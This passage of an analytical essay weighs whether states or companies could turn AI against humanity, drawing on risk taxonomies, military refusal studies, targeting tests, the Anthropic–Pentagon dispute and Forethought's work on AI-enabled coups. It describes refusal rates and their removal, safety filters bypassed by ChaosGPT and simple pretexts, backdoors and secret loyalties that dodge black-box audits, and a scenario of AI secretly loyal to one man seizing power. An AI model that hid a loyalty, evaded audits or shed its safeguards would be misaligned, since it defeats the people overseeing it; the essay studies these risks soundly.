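# Could AI trained by states or companies be turned against humanity, and is that probable?

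## What the claim says and the premises it needs

One warning about artificial intelligence (AI) is that state agencies or AI companies will train systems to do harm, or will build systems that come to treat people as expendable, and that the result will probably be a disaster for humanity. Vold and Harris (2021), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, trace this worry to the novelist Samuel Butler, who suggested in 1863 that machines might one day hold "supremacy over the world and its inhabitants", and to the mathematician Alan Turing, who warned in 1951 that intelligent machines would eventually take control. For decades afterwards, the idea appeared often in films but rarely in academic writing.

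Yampolskiy (2015), a computer scientist, gave an early and blunt statement of the deliberate version in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*. He sorted the ways a system could become dangerous by timing (before or after deployment) and by cause (on purpose, by mistake, through its environment, or independently, by modifying itself). He thought a revolt by self-aware robots was probably the least likely path. His main concern was deliberate design, chiefly of robot soldiers, drones and cyber weapons. He reasoned that this kind of danger is the hardest to defend against because someone who sets out to build a harmful system can also put every other kind of fault into it. His argument addresses how bad such a system would be. It doesn't estimate how likely anyone is to build one that endangers everybody, which the word "probably" in the claim requires.

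### Misuse and loss of control

The claim has two versions, misuse and loss of control. In misuse, someone trains or orders an AI system to cause the harm. Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* counts a catastrophe as misuse if human decisions are its main cause, and leaves aside cases in which the AI works clearly and directly against its operators' decisions. Those cases belong to loss of control, where nobody directs the harm and the people responsible for the system cannot correct it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, reserves the term "loss of control" for systems that operate outside anyone's control when regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible.

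Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) point out in *Misalignment or misuse?* that misuse and loss of control require opposite behavior from an AI. They discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system much better than humans at every kind of intellectual work. A would-be dictator can use an AGI to subjugate a population only if it follows his instructions, whereas an AGI that takes over on its own account has stopped following anyone's. Most safety work at AI companies aims to remove misalignment, which is a system's tendency to pursue ends that its developers or users did not intend. Success would reduce the danger of an AI takeover but might increase the danger of misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that many current techniques plausibly do increase the danger of misuse, although they regard the tradeoff as something to investigate case by case rather than an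 inescapable dilemma.

This makes the claim harder to defend by collecting examples, because obedience in AI systems is evidence for one danger and disobedience is evidence for the other. A single system cannot both obey and disobey the same people at the same time, though a world with many developers could contain systems of both kinds.

Misuse can also lead to loss of control. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes ChaosGPT, an open-source project released a month after the language model GPT-4. Its makers bypassed the model's safety filters and instructed it to "destroy humanity". It compiled research on nuclear weapons and sent some tweets, but achieved nothing. If it had been able to survive and spread on its own, its makers might have had no way to stop it.

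### How a model is made, and where its makers can shape it

The systems at issue are mostly large models, which are trained rather than programmed line by line. Each is a network of simple processing units joined by connections whose varying strengths are called "weights". Developers run examples through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the network's mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report* divides this work into stages, and an organisation can intervene at each stage for its own purposes.

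Developers first collect and clean a very large body of text, images or sound, and then pretrain the model on it. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model with broad knowledge but no specific task. Developers can filter dangerous material out of the data, such as knowledge of biological threats, or leave it in if they want the model to have that knowledge. Yampolskiy notes that anyone with the necessary access, even a janitor, might also alter the software to sabotage it.

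Developers have the most direct influence on a model's conduct after pretraining. They can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, or use reinforcement learning, which means letting it produce outputs and rewarding the ones they like. Models learn refusal, the habit of declining requests they judge harmful, at this stage. A military agency could instead fine-tune a model on strike decisions, and a ruling party could reward answers that favour the party. The change required may be small. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how researchers in 2022 altered an AI system for designing medicines so that it rewarded toxicity instead of penalising it. Within six hours it had generated designs for 40,000 candidate chemical warfare agents, including the known nerve agent VX, though somebody would still have had to make the substances.

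An agency also does not need to build a model from scratch. The *International AI Safety Report* estimates that developing a leading system that way costs hundreds of millions of dollars, whereas fine-tuning DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, reportedly cost about $10,000 after the far more expensive pretraining. Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Developers cannot recall the weights afterwards, and anyone who downloads them can remove the safeguards more easily than from a model that stays on the developer's servers.

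Finally, developers combine the model with other software and deploy it, increasingly as an agent. An agent pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, a memory and a computer it can operate. Whoever deploys the agent decides what it is allowed to access. A model that can do little damage as a customer-service chatbot can do a great deal with permission to run code on a power grid or move money.

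All of this gives makers influence over a model but not exact control. In one experiment that the safety report cites, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. The training had rewarded collecting the coin but had taught the agent to go to that location, and nobody could have told the difference until the coin moved. Training a system to be harmless can fail in this way, and so can training it to harm only its maker's enemies.

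### The argument in numbered premises

With these stages in view, the claim comes apart into four premises:

1. Some organisation trains a capable AI system to harm people, or to serve a few people at the expense of the rest.
2. The harm extends to people in general, because those who direct the system want that, because training in one kind of harm spreads to others, or because the system has goals that make people expendable.
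3. The system has the means to do harm on that scale.
4. Nobody stops it in time.

Much of the claim's appeal comes from premise 1, since armies have an obvious use for AI that helps them kill, but little follows from that premise alone. Suppose an army fine-tunes an existing vision model on images of enemy soldiers and vehicles, then connects it to drones that fire on whatever the model marks. The army has trained a system to harm people, so premise 1 holds, but it follows only that the system kills the army's enemies.

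Theemphasis on humanity requires a further premise, that the system's class of targets grows. The army's leaders could enlarge it by turning the drones on their own citizens. But even a murderous government wants some people alive, including its own members, so harm to people in general would require leaders who want to rule everyone or, much more rarely, to kill everyone. Alternatively, training a model to do narrow harm might make it hostile more widely, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Or the system might have goals of its own to which people are an obstacle, though this is hard to believe of a model that only classifies images and makes no plans. The claim also requires the system to have the means to threaten humanity, but drones have a limited range and somebody has to rearm them. Finally, the officers, the mechanics, the enemy and every other state would all have to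 fail to stop the system.

These additions are easier to accept for a general-purpose agent with access to military networks than for an image classifier, and there is no sharp line between the two. Yampolskiy wrote that telling a "malevolent AI" from a merely more effective weapon had become an important research problem. If every improved weapon counts as AI turned against humanity, premise 1 is trivially true and the claim no longer describes a distinct danger.

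The argument from loss of control can do without premise 1, because it doesn't require anyone to train a system to hurt people. Vold and Harris reconstruct the standard version, which starts from the possibility of building an AI system with a decisive strategic advantage over all other forms of intelligence. We may not be able to control a system with that advantage over us. A system's intelligence does not determine its goals (the orthogonality thesis), so an uncontrollable system might have goals that conflict with human values. AI systems with very different goals are also likely to converge on certain subgoals that are harmful to human interests (the instrumental convergence thesis). Vold and Harris conclude that it is possible to build AI systems that pose an existential threat to humanity.

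In the reduced argument, an organisation still has to build the system and put it to use, but premise 1 is replaced by the weaker premise that some organisation builds a capable system with goals nobody intended. A well-meaning developer can do that by accident, so more organisations might do it than have harmful aims. Premise 2 becomes harder to support. With no malicious director and no deliberate training in harm, the extension to people in general has to come from the system's own goals, so the argument is only as good as the case for instrumental convergence. The *International AI Safety Report* lists three conditions for loss of control that closely fit this reduced argument. The system must be able to undermine human control, it must have a propensity to use that ability harmfully, and people must deploy it where it has the opportunity to do so.

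### Where the claim sits among AI risks

Hendrycks and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, divide catastrophic AI risks into four sources by type of cause. Malicious use is intentional. The AI race, in which competition pushes companies and armies to deploy unsafe systems or hand decisions over to AI, is environmental or structural. Organisational risks are accidental, including leaks, thefts and neglected safety work inside organisations that build AI. Rogue AIs, the problem of controlling systems more intelligent than their makers, have an internal cause.

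Misuse by states and companies falls under malicious use, though much of what Hendrycks and colleagues discuss under that heading concerns terrorists and lone fanatics. Their "top-down" misuse concerns governments and corporations. Rulers who use AI for surveillance, propaganda and automated force could entrench themselves, perhaps permanently. Loss of control corresponds to rogue AIs. The AI race and organisational failures matter to both versions of the claim, mostly through premise 4, because hurried developers test less and careless ones may not notice what they have built.

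The race can also produce a disaster that neither version of the claim describes. If two armed states both automate their retaliation, a false alarm on one side could set off attack and counter-attack faster than any officer could intervene. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a flash war, after the Flash Crash of 2010, when trading algorithms reacting to one another wiped a trillion dollars off share prices within minutes, though the market soon recovered. The possibility of a flash war is a reason to fear military AI, but it is poor evidence for the claim, because no one would have turned AI against humanity and no system would have had a goal beyond its orders.

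Other classifications draw similar distinctions. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) separates misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. It concentrates on the first two because ordinary safety engineering should handle most mistakes. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of published AI risks, based its own classification on Yampolskiy's, which sorts risks by timing and cause.

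### How bad, and how likely

"Disaster for humanity" can mean two things. A catastrophe is harm on a global scale, from mass death to permanent subjugation, whether or not anyone survives. An existential catastrophe is narrower and means human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's power over its future. Vold and Harris illustrate the difference with nuclear war. Existing arsenals could kill on an unprecedented scale, but experts give a relatively low probability to extinction from nuclear war, which would more likely result from years of ruined land and scarcity than from the explosions themselves. A dictatorship that nobody could ever remove would also be an existential catastrophe, even though billions of people would still be alive.

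Martin rates how likely each kind of misuse is and, separately, how likely it is to end in existential catastrophe. He rates war as moderately plausible and highly severe, a stable worldwide totalitarian state as low in plausibility and moderate to high in severity, and a general decay of institutions as highly plausible but less severe. He says the scores rest on initial intuition, so they are weak estimates. They do show that the most likely bad outcome need not be the worst, so an argument that proves the first does not prove the second.

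An outcome is possible if nothing rules it out. It is worth guarding against if its chance multiplied by its severity justifies the precautions. For example, a one per cent chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of eighty million lives. An outcome is probable if it is more likely than not. Vold and Harris argue for possibility and expressly decline to assign probabilities. The *International AI Safety Report* records that some experts find loss of control implausible, while others take the middle position that it is likely enough, given its severity, to merit attention. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call the argument from instrumental convergence credible but do not claim that anyone has established it. The "probably" in the plain claim is stronger than the conclusion of any of these works.

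"Probable" sets a high standard for an argument with four premises, because the chance that all of them hold is the product of the chance of each, given the ones before it. If each had an 80 per cent chance, the conclusion would have a 41 per cent chance. For the conclusion to pass 50 per cent, each would need about 84 per cent. This calculation covers only one route to the outcome, and several organisations attempting different things over decades would create many. The premises also depend on one another. A government is normally the body that would stop a dangerous system, so premise 4 is much easier to believe when the government itself is training the system.

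## Whether states and developers train AI to cause harm

Premise 1 is the easiest of the four to check because armies and their suppliers are fairly open about what they want from AI. Somebody already trains systems to help kill an enemy, so the weak form of the premise is true. It is less clear how much that training involves and whether anyone intends to harm more than an enemy.

### Refusal as a defect

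Soldiers have to ask about weapons, killing and terrorism as part of their job, but commercial language models often refuse such requests. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (March 2026), FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues treat these refusals as a fault. They argue that soldiers have to understand terrorist tactics to defend against them, and that a model that refuses a legitimate question during an operation withholds information when time is short. All twenty authors work for EdgeRunner AI, which develops military language models.

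To measure how often models refuse military questions, US Army veterans wrote 221 questions without using AI. The main author had spent 20 years in the Special Forces. Each question had to be realistic, common in military work and likely to be refused. The researchers tested 31 public models and 3 of EdgeRunner's own military models. The public models answered between 1.5 per cent of the questions (OpenAI's small GPT-5 Nano) and 66.7 per cent (R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek). Amazon's Nova 2 Lite refused 98.2 per cent outright.

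One of EdgeRunner's own models did hardly any better. The company made EdgeRunner 20B by fine-tuning gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI publishes, for military work. It answered 3.0 per cent of the questions, the same share as the original, so the fine-tuning had not reduced its refusals. After the researchers altered it specifically to suppress refusals, it answered 69.5 per cent, and its scores on other military tasks fell by only 2 per cent on average. Raising the answer rate to 93 per cent lowered those scores by about 14 per cent. FitzGerald and colleagues conclude that armed forces need models whose later training never included the unwanted safety material.

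EdgeRunner's business is building such models, which is a reason to treat the recommendation with caution. The veterans chose questions that models were likely to refuse, so the results don't show how often a soldier would meet a refusal on an ordinary day. The test also measures only whether a model answers, not whether the answer is right. FitzGerald and colleagues would keep the safeguards that don't interfere with a mission.

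The paper is good evidence that a developer will deliberately train a model to assist with violence and say so in public. It is much weaker evidence of danger to people in general, because a model that answers a soldier's question about an enemy's tactics does roughly what a field manual does. The 2 per cent result is more worrying because it means that people can remove most of a model's refusals with little loss, and those people need not be soldiers.

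### Commercial models and military targets

Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (November 2026) tested whether commercial models would pick out people or military targets in drone and satellite images. The models usually complied, a simple pretext overcame most of the refusals, and no automatic filter blocked a request. In the drone scenes, most of which were synthetic, models often marked civilians, ambulances and surrendering soldiers as targets. Given real satellite images of Minab in Iran, many marked an elementary school. According to Vals AI, an American strike on that school in February 2026 killed more than 150 civilians, most of them children.

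Vals AI did not aim to measure targeting accuracy or how well the models would work inside a real weapon. Its researchers also avoided asking the models to decide on a strike, which models typically refuse to do. NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests* includes the companies' replies and notes that Vals AI's customers include parts of the US government. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the examples clearly break the company's rules, that the study assesses image recognition rather than competence in a military operation, and that additional safeguards would be in place soon. OpenAI also said that it prohibits such uses and is developing further safeguards.

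The study complicates premise 1 because it doesn't report that anyone trained these models to find targets. Their developers trained them to interpret images and follow instructions, which was enough for the task. An army that wants help with targeting may therefore not have to train a model.

Developers' choices still seem to matter a great deal. According to NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing*, Anthropic's Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, picked out targets in only 6 per cent of its responses to satellite images, whereas the later Opus 5.5 did so in 92 per cent. Over the same period, the figure for xAI's Grok models fell from 44 to 13 per cent. Opus 5.5 marked a school as a target in 69 per cent of responses, while OpenAI's three models never did. Vals AI's researchers link the change at Anthropic to the company's new "constitution" of January 2026,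 a document on how its models should behave, which they say dropped an earlier emphasis on peacefulness. That explanation rests largely on timing, and better image recognition might account for some of the rise. Anthropic had announced a rule on 8 October against using its models to build targeting software or weaponise drones, so a company's training can make a model more willing to assist with a use that the company forbids in writing.

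### Anthropic and the Department of War

Anthropic had already come into conflict with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, over the written rules for its model, Claude. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Anthropic's usage policy for the Department allowed it to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but still banned, among other things, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these two bans and could not see directly how the Department used Claude.

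In autumn 2025 the Department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses" (officials and reporters also used "all lawful purposes"). Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Department that Claude could not yet handle lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake, and that legislators had not anticipated what AI makes possible in surveillance when they wrote existing law. He did not argue that autonomous weapons are wrong in principle. On 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every Department contract to buy AI services.

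Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave the company until five o'clock on the 27th. He said he would designate it a supply-chain risk if it refused, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier whose products might expose it to spying or sabotage. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. Lin pointed out that this would have treated the company as essential to national security rather than as a threat to it. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Donald Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth publicly directed the Department to make the designation. Formal notice followed on 4 March, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

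The Department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in the uses the two limits forbade, which he described as mass surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", the local broadcaster WFMD reported. If that is true, the dispute was over who decides what the military may do with AI, not over a planned use. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) makes the government's case for the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, arguing that a supplier which reserves control over lawful military uses makes operations less certain. A commander could reasonably worry about this, and voters can't remove a software company's board as they can a government. But the argument depends on the law being adequate, which Amodei disputed for surveillance.

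Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Department had relied on two different statutes. It won in California on 27 August, when Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it due process. On 25 September it lost two to one in the D.C. Circuit Court of Appeals. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that, according to the majority, the second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, does not require bad intent by the supplier. The dissenting judge would have required malice. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and the majority found it reasonable for the Department to fear that a refusal during an operation could lead to deaths.

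On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing because the full court has reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018. No decision had been reported by the start of December 2026. Both rulings remain in effect in the meantime. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* notes that Lin's injunction still blocks the broader designation, while the Department may direct contractors to remove Anthropic's products from their work for it.

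Other laboratories reached agreements with the Department. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Department had many other vendors who had never raised its concerns. Elon Musk's xAI had reportedly accepted the "all lawful" standard for classified work a few days before the deadline, and OpenAI announced an agreement within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. OpenAI said it had kept prohibitions on mass domestic surveillance and on directing autonomous weapons. However, the contract language it published allowed all lawful purposes and barred the model from independently directing such weapons only where law or Department policy already required human control.

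This evidence shows strong pressure on developers that want military contracts to supply models that won't refuse, but it doesn't show the Department training an AI system to harm people indiscriminately. EdgeRunner's researchers call refusal a defect, and a federal appeals court has accepted possible refusals as grounds for treating a product as a security risk.

### What the Pentagon's own rule requires

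A limit that applies only where policy requires human control depends on what the policy requires. The main policy is DoD Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Department issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires designers to make autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level depends on the weapon and the circumstances, and a commander may exercise that judgment when deciding to launch a weapon that later selects its own target. The directive does not require a human to approve every attack, although people often say it does.

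Senior officials must approve most such weapons before development begins and again before troops receive them. Some systems are exempt, such as those that defend a ship or a base against a sudden mass of incoming missiles while an operator supervises. The Deputy Secretary can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. Developers must also test the weapons under realistic conditions and minimise failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", meaning attacks on the wrong people or things.

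The directive is a serious safety procedure, but it permits fully autonomous weapons, and a contract for "all lawful uses" would too. The Department can also revise the directive without asking Congress. If a company's contract limits uses by referring to Department policy, the Department can therefore change those limits, unless the contract specifies the policy in force when it was signed.

### China and Israel

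More evidence is available about the United States than about other states because American companies publish papers and sue their government. Evidence about other states comes mostly from journalists.

The best-documented Chinese case is ChatBIT. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use on back of Meta's Llama* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024, Reuters) describes a paper by six researchers from three institutions, two of them under the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of the People's Liberation Army. The researchers took an early version of Llama, whose weights the American company Meta publishes, and fine-tuned it on military dialogues to answer questions and help process intelligence. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but the company could not prevent it once the weights were public. The published work confirms that state researchers adapt other developers'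 models, which is cheaper than training their own. It does not establish that any unit used ChatBIT in operations, and answering questions about intelligence is some way from killing.

China has also told the United Nations which autonomous weapons it would ban. In a 2022 working paper, China called a weapon unacceptable if it was lethal, operated without any human control, could not be stopped once started, killed indiscriminately, and learned to behave in ways that went beyond what people expected. If a weapon must have all five features to be banned, the ban would cover very little that China or anyone else is likely to build, because hardly any general would want such a weapon.

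A disputed case from Israel involves AI much more directly in killing. For *Lavender*, published in *+972 Magazine*, Abraham (2024) interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers about a system of that name which the army used in Gaza. They said it had learned the characteristics of known militants and then scored almost everyone in the territory by how closely they resembled them. At one point it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. Officers described spending about twenty seconds on each name before authorising a strike, although they knew the system was wrong about one time in ten. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists and said Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources.

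If the officers' account is right, Lavender satisfies premise 1 more fully than any chatbot does, since a state trained it to select people to kill. It also shows one modest way a class of targets can grow. One source told Abraham that the developers had included employees of Gaza's internal security ministry, whom he did not regard as militants, among their training examples, and that this made the system more likely to pick out civilians. A loose definition in the training data was enough to widen the class, so nobody needed to decide to kill more civilians. Even so, the wider class was a few tens of thousands of people in one territory, and Lavender could only produce a list for officers to act on.

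### From chosen targets to everyone

Yampolskiy's case for worrying more about deliberate malice than spontaneous rebellion looks strong against this background. The organisations he worried about already exist and have budgets, whereas a rebellion would require a machine to develop hostile goals of its own. In *Unethical Research* (2016), Pistono and Yampolskiy listed groups that might try to create a malevolent AI, including armies seeking dominance, governments seeking control over their people, corporations seeking monopolies, criminals, and cults hoping to end the world.

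This argument has two problems as support for the claim. First, it compares deliberate malice with rebellion by self-aware robots, the least plausible kind of rebellion. An AI system doesn't have to be self-aware to act against its makers' wishes, so malice may be more likely than a robot revolt without being more likely than loss of control. Second, only the cults on the list want everyone dead, while the armies, governments, corporations and criminals all need other people to rule, tax, employ or rob. The fact that malicious AI is common therefore does not make omnicide, the killing of all human beings, likely.

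In *Who Would Destroy the World?*, Torres (2018) asks who would press a button that killed everyone, if one existed, and identifies several kinds of people: religious believers who think they must help bring about the apocalypse, radical environmentalists who see humanity as a disease of the planet, people who conclude on moral grounds that ending all life would end all suffering, and individuals with a personal hatred of humanity. For example, Eric Harris, one of the two killers at Columbine High School in 1999, wrote in his journal that he wanted no one to survive. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which expected a final war and tried to hasten it, recruited trained chemists, made the nerve agent sarin and released it on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing more than a dozen people.

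Aum was rich and patient compared with similar groups, but it came nowhere near killing the billions of people it aimed to kill. So far, only states have had the means to cause deaths on that scale, and none has had the motive. This is the most important fact in the comparison, and AI could change it. A capable model might supply some of the expertise that Aum had to recruit, and a group that obtained the weights of a military model would not have to remove its refusals first. But a model can't supply materials, laboratories or freedom from the police, so the danger from groups that want to kill everyone depends heavily on how much a lack of knowledge holds them back.

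Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing Long-Term Risks from Malevolent Actors*, worry about a malicious person who already controls a state. They define malevolence by four traits: narcissism, psychopathy, Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others) and sadism. Hitler, Stalin and Mao apparently had these traits to a high degree, and Althaus and Baumann suggest that such people are more likely than others to seek power and to gain it. Advanced AI would then greatly increase the harm that one of them could do. Diagnosing dead dictators from biographies is unreliable, and three cases don't show how many malevolent leaders did comparatively little damage. But the broader point, that a system of government sometimes puts a cruel person in charge, hardly depends on the psychology. Since a sadist needs living victims and a narcissist needs an audience, malevolent leaders are a stronger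 reason to fear tyranny and mass murder than extinction.

An obvious objection is that states want weapons that obey them and want to survive themselves, and there is good evidence for this. Directive 3000.09 requires developers to prevent unintended attacks. China favors banning weapons that nobody can stop. Even the American case against Claude was that it might not follow instructions. Governments have strong reasons to reject a system that might attack their own troops, and they would gain nothing from human extinction.

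Evidence from the Cold War gives this reply mixed support. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter to guarantee nuclear retaliation even if an attack had killed the country's leaders. Once sensors had detected nuclear explosions and contact with the leadership had ceased, officers in a bunker could launch rockets that transmitted firing orders to the surviving missiles. *The Dead Hand* (Hoffman, 2009) reports that Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version and decided against it. They wanted people in control, as the reply predicts. But they still built a system for killing a large part of humanity after their own state had fallen, because they thought it would deter attacks. A state that wants to survive can therefore have good reasons to build a catastrophic weapon, even if it hopes never to use it.

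The reply also assumes that a state has a single interest, but its orders come from particular people. In March 1945, with the war lost, Hitler no longer cared whether Germany survived him, and he ordered the destruction of its factories, bridges and power supplies. His armaments minister, Albert Speer, and many local officials obstructed the order, and much of what he wanted destroyed remained standing. Germany survived partly because Hitler depended on people who could refuse to carry out his orders.

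I therefore think a state is very unlikely to deliberately try to kill everyone, mainly because of the reply.

The reply is much weaker against subjugation. A ruler can want to subjugate people for entirely selfish reasons, and obedient machines would make it easier, whether he already governs or takes power in a coup. The reply also doesn't cover cases where a state fails to get the obedience it wants, for instance because training in violence has corrupted a model's other values, or because automated advisers escalate a crisis that their commanders meant to contain. Obedience offers no protection when the danger comes from the commander himself. Under another Hitler, the refusals that armies now pay to remove might be among the few things that could stop an order from being carried out.

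## Whether AI could be made loyal to a few people against everyone else

Hitler was thwarted in 1945 because he depended on other people. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar ask what would happen if a ruler no longer had to rely on anybody. Their argument assumes AI systems that obey people who want power, so it doesn't depend on a malfunction.

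### Why rulers have needed other people

Even a dictator needs soldiers to enforce his orders, civil servants to administer them and workers to pay for them. Any of these people can refuse, stall or talk to a journalist. Davidson explains how this affects coups in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. Officers seize the government by force in a military coup, while in an executive coup a head of state removes the checks on his own power one by one, as happened in Venezuela.

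Davidson's account of military coups follows Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers don't want to shoot at one another, so they side with whoever they expect to win. Plotters therefore capture a radio station, announce that the generals support them and occupy a few important buildings. If nobody contradicts the announcement, it becomes true because people believe it. A tenth of an army can take a country this way while the rest, who may well prefer the old government, wait to see what everyone else does. Soldiers' expectations can also protect a government. American soldiers expect one another to uphold the Constitution, so a general planning a coup would struggle to find a battalion willing to join. A junta also has to govern afterwards, and Davidson mentions one in Ghana that became so unpopular that it handed power back.

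### How AI could remove the need

Forethought is considering AI far more capable than today's, which would surpass the best human experts at designing weapons, planning, persuading and hacking, and could operate robots good enough to replace soldiers. Most of the argument applies only if someone builds such systems. In that case, Davidson and his co-authors think three things would make a coup easier: AI that is openly loyal to a leader, AI with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities.

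A president could argue openly, without a conspiracy, for military AI that is loyal to him. He could point out that he is commander-in-chief, that drones have never checked whether orders were legal, and that a rival power is arming fast. Davidson isn't confident that the letter of American law would forbid a robot army that obeyed the president alone, although he thinks the Constitution's purpose clearly would. Contracts might not prevent it either, since the clause the Department of War demanded from Anthropic permitted all lawful uses. A president with such an army could ignore a court and send drones to clear away the protest that followed, which human soldiers might refuse to do.

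An AI with a secret loyalty serves someone outside the chain of command. For example, it could appear to work for the army that bought it but actually work for the chief executive of the company that built it.

Exclusive access to an AI model gives a few people capabilities that nobody else has. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos* discusses the recent example of Claude Mythos, which Anthropic considered too dangerous for public release, and argues that such a model reduces the number of allies plotters need to cause targeted disruption. Disruption falls far short of governing a country, but the example shows that keeping a dangerous model from the public, though a sensible precaution against terrorists, also leaves it in the hands of a few people.

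Each of these advantages makes the others easier to get. A chief executive whose AI researchers openly obey him can order them to build a secret loyalty into the next model. A president with the best AI strategist in the country can ask it how to get a loyal army past Congress.

### What makes a loyalty secret

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) calls a model secretly loyal if its outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor, the "principal", and nobody has disclosed this to the people who operate, audit or use it.

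Computer scientists know a simpler kind of tampering, the backdoor, in which a fixed trigger sets off a fixed response. A model might write sound code until a certain phrase appears in a request, and then insert a security flaw. A fully loyal model doesn't need the phrase, but it has to recognise when its principal's interests are at stake and work out what would help, even in situations the principal never foresaw. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* treats this as a difference of degree, measured by how wide a range of circumstances activates the loyalty and how freely the model chooses what to do. An auditor who searches only for a trigger phrase could miss a broad loyalty.

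Open loyalty may be just as dangerous as secret loyalty, but people can see it and argue about it. If a company published rules requiring its model to favour the chief executive, customers could leave and legislators could object. Kwon and colleagues think such pressure might deal with open loyalties, but that secret ones require technical detection methods. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that testing a finished model from the outside rarely exposed a secret loyalty, while checking the training data did identify the tampered examples.

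The nearest thing to a real case is only weak evidence that AI could be made loyal to a few people. According to the newsletter *Five Things* (2026), in July 2025 xAI's model Grok consulted Elon Musk's stated views before answering politically sensitive questions. xAI called this unintended. If that is true, nobody deliberately made Grok loyal to Musk, and in any case the behavior did not stay secret. Repeating an owner's opinions is also very different from helping him seize power.

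A lasting loyalty would be harder to instil. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that companies keep training their models, so a loyalty inserted in the ninth month of a year-long training run has to survive three more months of training. The attacker would also have to teach the model to resist correction. That is probably too difficult for a researcher working alone, and the essay predicts that attackers will wait until AI systems can do AI research and then use them to do the tampering.

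### Project Prometheus

Forethought illustrates the argument with several short scenarios, one of which combines all three dangers. In it, the US government merges the country's leading AI work into a single body, Project Prometheus, in 2030 and gives a Dr Nathan Reeves very broad authority over it. The merger removes competition, which had itself been a check, and leaves no other laboratory with systems good enough to examine the project's.

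Once Reeves has an AI system that can improve itself, he gradually replaces his human researchers with AI systems that obey only him. This leaves nobody on the staff who might object, resign or go to a newspaper.

Reeves then starts to fear that Pentagon officials will turn his technology into a weapon. He consults an AI adviser that nobody else can use, and it recommends making all future systems secretly loyal to him. A rule against the AI giving such help, or a log of his conversations that somebody else read, might have stopped him, but the story contains neither. He gives the order, and each generation of AI builds the loyalty into the next.

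Outside organisations test the new systems rigorously but find nothing, because the project is so far ahead of them. The armed forces then deploy drones, tanks and communication networks that all share the loyalty, with no machines from an independent supplier to oppose them. When the president tries to escalate a conflict with a foreign power, Reeves orders combat robots to surround the White House. The generals can't countermand him, and the robots lack the scruples a soldier might have. Reeves declares himself head of state and promises a "more rational governance structure".

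Reeves tampers with the systems because he distrusts what other people would do with them, and plenty of decent people might reason the same way. He is not one of the malevolent leaders Althaus and Baumann fear. The least convincing step is the one from the laboratory to the army. Davidson told AXRP that a general-purpose model probably wouldn't control every robot directly. It would have to design hundreds of specialised systems for hundreds of kinds of equipment and keep them all under one person's control, while a military that already worries about Chinese sabotage reviewed the designs. He thinks this might be impossible.

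### One country, its rivals and the leading laboratory

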